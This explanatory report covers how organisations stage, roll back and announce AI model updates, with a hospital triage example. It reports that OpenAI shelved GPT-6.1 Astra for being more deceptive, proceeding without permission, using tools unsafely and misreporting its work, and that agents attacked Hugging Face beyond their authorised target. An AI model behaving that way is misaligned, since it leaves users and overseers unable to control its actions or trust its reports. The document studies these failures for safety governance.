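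Afterwards OpenAI promised that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even if the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early-access phase for some updates, and said it would give hands-on testing more weight. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. No one can tell whether a company keeps such promises until a later update raises doubts before launch.

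### GPT-6.1 Astra, a release that OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, confirmed the reasons in an on-the-record interview, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about the work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

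Other details come from the newspaper's account and from articles that repeat it. These include reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes continued without asking permission, and tried to use external tools in unsafe ways. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain told the newspaper that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the report did not name. Without the names, scores or pass marks, an outsider cannot judge how far short the model fell.

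Mint reports that the candidate had also improved by becoming less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Persistence and overstepping may be closely related, because an agent that keeps trying has more chances to go beyond what the user allowed.

OpenAI had already built a test for overstepping after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. It measures how often a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra, the incumbent in September, never did. But in a different simulation, the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. Turning an incident into a permanent test is good practice, but a model that passes may still have the underlying tendency.

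The 2026 decision does not prove that OpenAI had learned from 2025. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently did worse than its predecessor on measured tests, and OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny at the time for a series of incidents. This case did not test OpenAI's 2025 promise to stop a launch if experienced testers were uneasy even though the measurements looked good.

Shelving the candidate did not delay OpenAI's releases for long. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra launched in November with wider monitoring and stricter filters. It was OpenAI's first public model to reach the company's "high" risk level for speeding up AI development. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*, subscribers to four kinds of plan and API developers all got access on the same day.

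### A controlled test of staged upgrades

Two cases from one company cannot show how often a staged procedure stops bad updates. Measuring that requires deliberately releasing updates already known to be good or bad. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Governed Capability Evolution*, using a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects.

The test used 42 candidate upgrades, six sound and eight faulty for each of the three skills. A screen compared each candidate with the current version to check whether the rest of the system could still call it, whether existing rules still covered its permissions, whether its behaviour had shifted, and whether the system could still recover if it failed. The screen rejected 18 of the 24 faulty candidates and accepted all 18 sound ones.

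The six that got through were mild versions of the same faults. Some raised the rate of anomalies by 0.04, just under the screen's threshold of 0.05, and the others slightly weakened recovery. Qin and colleagues report that a shadow run or monitoring after release caught both kinds. Shadow runs caught 40 percent of the regressions detected before release, including every case of unstable retrying, all of which isolated tests had missed.

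After six rounds of upgrades, robots that installed every candidate immediately succeeded at 72.9 percent of tasks, compared with 67.4 percent for robots that used the staged procedure and 65.5 percent for robots that never upgraded. The staged procedure therefore kept only about a quarter of the improvement, though the difference between staged and immediate upgrades was not statistically significant with 15 runs. Staging also reduced the rate of unsafe activations in the final round from 60 percent to zero.

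The result of 18 out of 24 shows mainly that the screen works on faults its designers had in mind, because the researchers planted each fault to violate one of the four properties that the screen measures. The same eight fault designs also recur across three similar skills, so the result is closer to six out of eight. The repeat-prescription fine-tune, whose side effect nobody foresaw, is a harder kind of case. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the faults were planted and that they ran no trial on a physical robot, and they suggest using faults that arise by accident in real training.

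### What rollback cannot undo

Even in the simulator, returning to the previous version worked in only about 80 percent of attempts after conditions had changed. Rollback is easier there than on a real robot because the program can instantly restore the robot's earlier position.

An upgrade can break its own rollback procedure. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a new grasping skill uses 40 percent more force and skips a check on the robot's alignment. Each grasp stays within the safety limits, but the rollback procedure relied on that check. The hospital should therefore practise a rollback during the small-share stage, when a failed rollback would affect few patients.

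Restoring the incumbent doesn't get a reply to patients whose emergencies the candidate has already missorted. The hospital has to find their messages, which it can do only if its log records which version sorted each one. After three weeks at 5 percent of traffic, it would have 1,500 messages to reread, which would take about four hours at ten seconds each. After three weeks at full release, it would have 30,000, or about 83 hours' work. Agents make this problem worse because, as Qi and colleagues point out, an agent with tools can take irreversible actions. For example, if an agent emails a patient to double a dose, rolling back the agent doesn't unsend the email.

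If the updated model stored notes about patients or instructions to itself, the previous version will read them after the rollback. The updated model's decisions may also have been added to the examples for the next fine-tune. Each stored entry should be labeled with the model version that wrote it, so that engineers can remove what a faulty version wrote.

Nurses who have used the candidate model for two months have adapted to it, so some of the incumbent's old errors will surprise them after a rollback.

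If the provider has retired the old model, the hospital may have nothing to return to except sorting messages by hand. Even if the old weights are still available, they may have to run with a newer prompt or triage guideline that nobody has tested with them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, warns against assuming that evidence for one configuration still holds after a material change. The hospital should store and restore the whole configuration, then rerun its stored messages on it.

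A developer that lets anyone download a model's weights cannot withdraw them later, so it has to finish all its checks before release. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for delaying an open-weight model, saying that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back".

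The timing of a rollback also matters. The survey notes that stopping a robot immediately can be hazardous if it is balancing or carrying a load. Stopping a software agent partway through a task can also cause problems. If the hospital shuts off its booking agent after the agent has cancelled an appointment but before it has made the new one, the patient is left without an appointment. The agent should first finish or undo the current booking, or hand it to a member of staff.

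### Urgent fixes

A slow procedure protects patients from bad changes, but it also delays fixes to the deployed model. Suppose the model starts misclassifying three emergencies a week because it does not recognise the name of a newly recalled inhaler. If the fix had to wait for a two-week full review, the model would misclassify six more.

The hospital should first look for the fix with the most predictable effects. Adding the inhaler's name to the word-based alarm takes minutes and doesn't change the model. The next choice is to return to the previous version, if it doesn't have the same fault. Adding a sentence to the prompt is quick, but its effect on other messages is uncertain. Retraining takes longest and is the hardest to predict. In April 2025 OpenAI used two of these fixes, changing the prompt on a Sunday night to reduce the harm while it prepared to return to the previous version.

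The shortened procedure might have four steps:

1. Two named people agree, and record why, that waiting would do more harm than the change is likely to do.
2. An engineer runs the candidate fix on all stored emergencies and past incidents. If any emergency moves to a lower class, the fix does not go live.
3. The fix goes live with a date, no more than two weeks away, by which the full review must end.
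4. If the review overruns or rejects the fix, nurses sort the affected messages by hand until there is a better one.

The fourth step is there because simply letting a fix expire would bring the original fault back.

Skipping the assessment is dangerous, as it was at the plant where workers swapped valves during an overnight emergency. Even a fix meant to improve safety can do harm, such as a filter that blocks patients' messages about self-harm. The hospital should count how often staff use the short procedure. If they label ten of its 40 yearly changes "urgent", they are probably using the procedure to avoid review.

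### What to tell users

An update can make staff's knowledge of a model outdated without any visible sign. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines a problem that Hatherley named in earlier work, in which expert users cannot explain why the current version of a model answers an input differently from the previous one.

They describe three ways it can happen. The information may not exist, because nobody recorded what changed. It may exist where users cannot reach it in time, such as in technical documentation that a doctor cannot stop to read during acute care. Or users may have it but be unable to apply it, because it is too technical or vague.

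Ferrario and Hatherley propose notifying users when a change is large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. This threshold can differ by role, since an engineer and a nurse need to know different things. Ferrario and Hatherley reject the simplest policies. Telling users about every change would make the important ones easy to miss, and telling them nothing would leave them relying on a system that no longer behaves as they expect. Stopping updates would leave the model out of date as conditions change.

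A threshold works only on changes that somebody has measured. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle, so a threshold based on that expectation would not have triggered an announcement. The hospital can measure changes with the shadow run, which shows how many messages of each kind change class. The hospital might then notify triage nurses whenever more than 2 percent of any kind of message changes class, or whenever any emergency moves to a less urgent class.

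OpenAI's later promise to announce even subtle updates is compatible with the warning about overload if every change goes in a public log and the people whose work is affected get a separate, short notice. A useful notice for the hospital would read: "From Monday, messages about new inhalers will usually go to 'same day' instead of 'this week'. The model is now more likely to miss chest symptoms that patients mention alongside a prescription request. Please check those yourself." This tells nurses what to do differently without explaining what changed in the weights. Ferrario and Hatherley likewise hold that users need to understand a change well enough to act on it, but do not need a complete account of its causes.

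During a staged release, two versions of the model run at the same time, so they may sort identical messages from two patients on the same morning into different queues. The screen should show which version sorted each message. Otherwise a nurse who notices the difference will probably blame chance or a colleague, and the hospital will miss one of the earliest signs of a problem with the update.
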